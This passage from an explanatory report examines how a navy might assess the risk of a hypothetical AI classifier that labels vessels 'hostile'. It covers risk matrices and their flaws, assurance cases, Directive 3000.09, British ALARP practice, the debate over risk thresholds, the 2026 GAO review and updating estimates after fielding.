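Until the navy has tested its watch officers, the second row is the safer starting point. The head of acquisition decides whether to use the system.

### Restricting the use

An official who finds a risk too high can approve a narrower use. The simplest restriction for the patrol ships is to keep the classifier out of the strait, so that the risk stays Serious instead of rising to High.

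The navy could also allow the "hostile" label only in conditions that the tests covered. In the earlier fog example, all 1.2 wrong shots a year happened in thick fog. Turning the label off in fog would reduce the calculated rate to zero, but a limited test in clear weather is not enough evidence to record a rate of zero. Crews may also break the rule. If they left the label on in one foggy encounter in ten, the fleet would still fire on 0.12 civilian vessels a year, or 0.0005 per ship-month. The risk would then be Serious instead of High.

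Limiting the classifier to advice reduces its influence further. The captain already decides on every shot, but the word "hostile" on a display may push him towards firing. The navy could remove the word and let the classifier only suggest which contacts the officer should examine first. Even if this cut wrong shots tenfold, to 0.006 a year, the rate would be 0.000025 per ship-month, which is still Remote, so the risk would still be Serious. To reach Medium, the navy would need fewer than about 0.00024 wrong shots a year, or one in roughly 4,000 years.

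Each restriction also leaves crews with less help, so the official needs an estimate of how many more attack boats they would miss. Without it, the restricted version will look safer than it is.

### Faults of risk matrices

The tenfold improvement that left the rating unchanged illustrates a general fault in risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that, judged against numerical measures of risk, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

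Many of the other pairs are ties. In the Catastrophic and Remote cell, one weapon might have a 1 in a million chance each month of killing one person, and another might have a 99 in 100,000 chance each month of killing 200 people. The second weapon's expected number of deaths is about 200,000 times higher, but both are Serious risks.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a fault in a radar has a 1 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss. The matrix classes this fault as Catastrophic and Remote, so the risk is Serious, with an expected loss of $10. A fault in a crane has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss. This fault is Critical and Remote, so the risk is only Medium, with an expected loss of $8,100. An official who spent the safety budget on the higher-rated risk would repair the radar, even though the crane has the larger expected loss.

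Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more frequent mishaps are less severe. This pattern is common in weapons, where small faults happen often and disasters are rare.

The cells also don't show how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose instructors test the patrol ships' later checks (the radio call and the captain's own look) and find one miss in 100 trials. The best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. At that rate, the fleet would fire on 0.33 civilian vessels a year, which makes the mishap Occasional and the risk High. Three misses in 300 trials also give a best estimate of 1%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, which keeps the risk Serious. If the team enters only the best estimate, both sets of trials lead to the same cell.

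A programme can also exploit the table by rating each cause of a false label separately. If four causes each lead to 0.0004 wrong shots per ship-month, each is a Serious risk, but together they lead to 0.0016, which is a High risk.

Defenders of the matrix can argue that it is mainly meant to determine which official makes a decision. Four levels are enough for that, and a busy official can read them at a glance. But the official needs more than the level to make the decision, particularly when the evidence is limited.

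### Assurance cases

An assurance case can supply the missing detail. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each. They also record their assumptions and the reasons for doubt.

For the patrol ships, the main claim might be that the fleet fires on no more than 0.23 civilian vessels a year in home waters in peacetime. It would depend on five smaller claims (with invented evidence):

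- The classifier puts a false "hostile" label on at most 1 contact in 1,000. In a test of 3,000 independent contacts, it made no such error.
- Watch officers miss at most 6.4% of the false labels. Instructors inserted 1,200, and the officers missed 60.
- The later checks miss at most 2.9% of those that remain, based on three misses in 300 trials.
- The classifier and the crews do not tend to fail together.
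- The traffic, the crews and the model stay as they were in the tests.

Multiplying the three limits gives 120 × 0.064 × 0.029, or about 0.22 wrong shots a year. This is 0.0009 per ship-month, just inside the Remote band. The method used for the first limit gives too low a value at most 5% of the time, and the methods for the other two do so at most 2.5% of the time each, so the chance that at least one of the three limits is too low is at most 10%.

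No such calculation exists for the fourth claim. Suppose an experienced reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the checks fail together in fog, which would mean 1.2 wrong shots a year. The expected rate becomes 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 1.2, or 0.32 a year, which makes the mishap Occasional and the risk High. This one doubt about shared failures affects the rating more than 4,500 trials do, which a single cell in a matrix would not show. The navy should therefore spend its next month of testing on crews in fog.

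How far an assurance case can be trusted depends on how thoroughly people have looked for reasons it might be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, the British term for an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A navy can reduce the risk of such mistakes by paying someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the argument.

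### Directive 3000.09

For weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, adds requirements to those of the safety standard. The January 2023 edition appears to be the latest public one. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review.

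The 2023 directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" in three things. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is less strict than the ordinary meaning, which would require the lowest possible risk, and a weapon could reach that only by never firing. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

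Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the tests were proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating area requires a new review.

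The existing patrol ships would not need this review because the classifier only suggests targets and the captain selects them, which makes the ship's gun semi-autonomous under the directive. An automatic gun that nobody could stop would need the review. An automatic gun with a 20-second delay might not, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden attacks by "materiel targets". The directive does not specify whether a boat with people aboard is such a target. The review depends on how people control a weapon and what it is for, not on the estimated risk, so the matrix could rate both automatic guns as High risk even if only one of them needed the review.

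The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that finds and ranks targets on a headquarters computer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right. By that definition, the directive could cover the patrol ships' classifier even if the navy had not yet connected it to a gun.

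Two features weaken the review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would write into US law a duty to give notice of these waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new edition of the directive replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

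### British practice

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The owner of a risk must adopt a further safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

British safety regulators also use numerical guides. They generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

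Suppose 50,000 people regularly travel through the patrol ships' waters. The earlier estimate of 0.12 deaths a year gives each of them a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million, which falls in the middle range. The navy would then have to consider the detector of unfamiliar vessels, which cuts false labels from 120 to 33 a year and would save about 1.7 lives over 20 years. If the navy values each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is about £3.5 million. The navy would have to buy the detector if it cost £1 million, and probably even if it cost £5 million, because that cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. It could refuse to buy the detector at £200 million.

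Under the US matrix, the detector would not change the rating, because the rate is Remote with or without it. The contrast with the British rule is smaller in practice, since MIL-STD-882E also calls for programmes to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The British rule differs mainly in the burden of proof. The owner has to show that a further safeguard is not worth having, while a US programme can stop when an official accepts the risk.

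The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, works alongside the ministry's existing safety rules. It covers AI throughout its life and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for its responsible use. Neither the directive nor ALARP removes the problem of estimation. If the navy does not know whether the detector would save two lives or 20, it cannot say what price would be grossly disproportionate. ALARP also comes from workplace safety law, which was not written for the decision to fire on an enemy, so in war it is more useful for comparing designs than as a legal limit.

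### The dispute over thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US policy group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI is escaping the limits that apply to other dangerous technology. They distinguish a risk tolerance, how much risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. No legislature or international body has set either for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own standards instead, and use a race with China to justify weaker ones.

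The paper's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year per 10,000 people exposed and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The paper also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher. Starr worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone does not explain why a country would have to give up such limits. He also held that in a democracy an engineer's role is only to measure the risk, and society's representatives decide how much to accept.

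For the patrol ships, the peacetime risk of 2.4 in a million is about one-fortieth of Starr's upper limit. In the invented war, ten wrong shots a year would kill about 20 people, or 4 in 10,000 of those exposed, which is four times the limit. A threshold of this kind would allow the classifier in peacetime and require a new decision if war broke out.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat limits for US weapons as already established. MIL-STD-882E defines no risk that is too high to accept, so a service that formally accepts a High risk from an AI weapon has followed the standard. Starr's figures were for power stations. Khlaaf and Myers West are more convincing about evidence. They warn that AI developers use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much looser exercises than safety engineers do. An official could then sign a risk acceptance that looks normal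 but lacks the usual supporting evidence.

They also doubt that AI brings the claimed military advantage. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army corps that used Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in 2003. The smaller staff is evidence against their view, but it does not show whether the targets were correct.

The opposing argument begins with the risk of delay. The Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. It calls for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted by KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and sets a goal of putting new commercial models into use within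 30 days of their public release. On the related issue of speed, the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV.

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this view to defences against drones in a memorandum ordering their faster approval. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials may give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and must sign an explanation if they refuse a request. Services may not repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that the memorandum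 does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

Delay does cause harm, and an assessor can estimate that harm in the same units as the risk. Suppose the patrol ships' classifier would save 0.3 lives a year by warning crews of attack boats, after subtracting the deaths from its expected errors. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the checks fail together in fog, which would add about 2.3 deaths a year. A year of trials would find the problem, while the navy would need two years of service to trace it without them.

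- Waiting a year for the trials costs 0.3 lives.
- Skipping the trials costs 0.1 × 2 × 2.3, or about 0.46 lives.

The trials are worth the wait here, but they would not be if attacks increased and the classifier saved one life a year. The case for speed is therefore strong for a tool that protects a base under drone attack and weak for one that meets no present threat. A general claim that delay is riskier cannot settle individual cases, because it contains neither figure. As a third option, the navy could use the classifier in clear weather at once and keep the label off in fog until the trials end.

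A 30-day deadline would also leave time for a meaningful test. If all 20 ships ran a new classifier for a month without showing its labels to the crews, they would collect 10,000 contacts. If someone established what each vessel was and found no false labels, the result would exclude false-label rates above about 1 in 3,300. The test would not cover how the crews respond to the new model.

Supporters of military AI also compare it with people, who make fatal identification errors too. In 2015 a US aircraft killed 42 people when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for another target. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for an attacker. If a machine would make fewer such errors, refusing to use it would also lead to deaths.

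These cases show that human error is serious, but they give no error rate to compare with a machine's, because nobody knows how many people and buildings the same crews and analysts identified correctly. The comparison must also cover the whole system, because a classifier that advises a crew corrects some of the crew's errors and adds some of its own. The navy would need the number of wrong shots per 100,000 contacts from ships with the classifier and from similar ships without it.

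Khlaaf and Myers West reject any comparison with human performance because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on an average, since a model that makes half as many errors as a person could still make them on 20 ships in the same week. But excluding the comparison goes too far, because crews will continue to identify vessels if the navy refuses the classifier. Knowing the human error rate helps show whether the classifier would save lives. A separate limit on the worst plausible outcome can then protect against faults shared across ships, even when the classifier's average is better than a person's.

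### The Government Accountability Office's 2026 review

On 14 October 2026, GAO published evidence about how closely programmes follow the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, which come from a 2021 memorandum and include real-time monitoring. It surveyed officials from ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memorandum was not a binding instruction, although the department had signalled that programmes should follow it.

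Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks of using the system in an operational environment. Finding hazards is the first step of the safety process, so an assessor might worry more about the four projects that reported none. Four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

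Ten projects are too few to estimate the department's share precisely. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share from 11% to 60%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. But engineers have to plan for monitoring early, because a ship that does not store its pictures cannot send them to inspectors later.

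The office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter setting how often it should meet. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing shortage, although officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

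Three senators had raised a similar concern in September. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that they feared the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. GAO's findings support the first fear, but they describe plans and staffing rather than errors, so they do not show that any of the ten systems fails more often than its developers expect.

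### Revising the estimate after fielding

Monitoring matters because the official accepted the risk based on an estimate that was partly a guess. According to the standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, data from service can lower the accepted risk as well as raise it.

A navy can combine new data with an old test by adding up the failures and contacts from both. Suppose the patrol ships' classifier made 3 false "hostile" labels in a test of 3,000 contacts. In the first six months at sea, inspectors check 600 random contacts and find 4 more false labels. The combined rate is 7 in 3,600, or about 2 per 1,000. If crews catch the same share of these errors as before, the fleet will fire on an average of 0.12 civilian vessels a year and the risk stays Serious.

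That calculation assumes the rate of false labels is the same at sea as in the test. If the true rate were still 1 in 1,000, inspectors would find four or more false labels in 600 contacts only about one time in 300. Conditions at sea therefore probably differ from those in the test. The 600 contacts at sea alone give a rate of 6.7 per 1,000, which means 0.4 wrong shots a year and a High risk. An assessor should use the rate at sea until someone explains the difference, even though it comes from fewer contacts.

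Before fielding the system, the navy should decide what inspection results will trigger action. Suppose it inspects 100 contacts a month and switches off the label if two or more are falsely marked hostile. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger a shutoff about once in 18 years. If the rate rose ninefold, detecting the change would take a little over four months on average. Inspecting 500 contacts a month, and switching off the label at four or more false labels, would shorten that delay to about six weeks and cause a false alarm only about once in 48 years. An official who wants a faster warning can compare the cost of the additional inspections with the harm the fleet might do during the longer delay.

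Good results should also change the estimate, but only by lowering the probability of the possibilities they make unlikely. In the assurance case, a reviewer gave a 1 in 10 chance to a shared weakness that would cause 1.2 wrong shots a year. A year in which the fleet fires on no civilian vessel would reduce that chance to about 4%, and a second such year would reduce it to about 1.5%. The expected rate would then fall just below the boundary between Occasional and Remote, which would lower the risk from High to Serious. The same two years would provide almost no evidence about whether the ordinary rate is 0.06 or 0.2 a year, and they count in full only if the navy has kept the same model.
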